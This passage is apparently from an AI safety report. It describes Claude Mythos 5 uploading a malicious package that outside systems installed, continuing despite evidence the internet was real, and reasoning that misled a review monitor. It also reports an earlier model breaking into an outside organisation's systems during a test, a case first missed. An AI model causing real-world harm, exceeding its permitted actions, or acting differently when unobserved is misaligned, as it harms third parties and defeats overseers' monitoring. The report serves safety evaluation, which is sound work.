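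Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. Researchers reran the episode from just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was live stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of reruns. Its stated belief therefore only partly explains its behaviour. The reruns may overstate the problem, since each began in the middle of a record that could already contain harmful actions.

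The stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about 50 per cent. But judging actions alone has its own weakness. A different monitor, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of an internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

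If a system can recognise monitoring, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about its goals, because it may act differently when it thinks nobody is checking. A good record can also be incomplete if the search for incidents missed some. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of that model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the case, and the company found it only in August.
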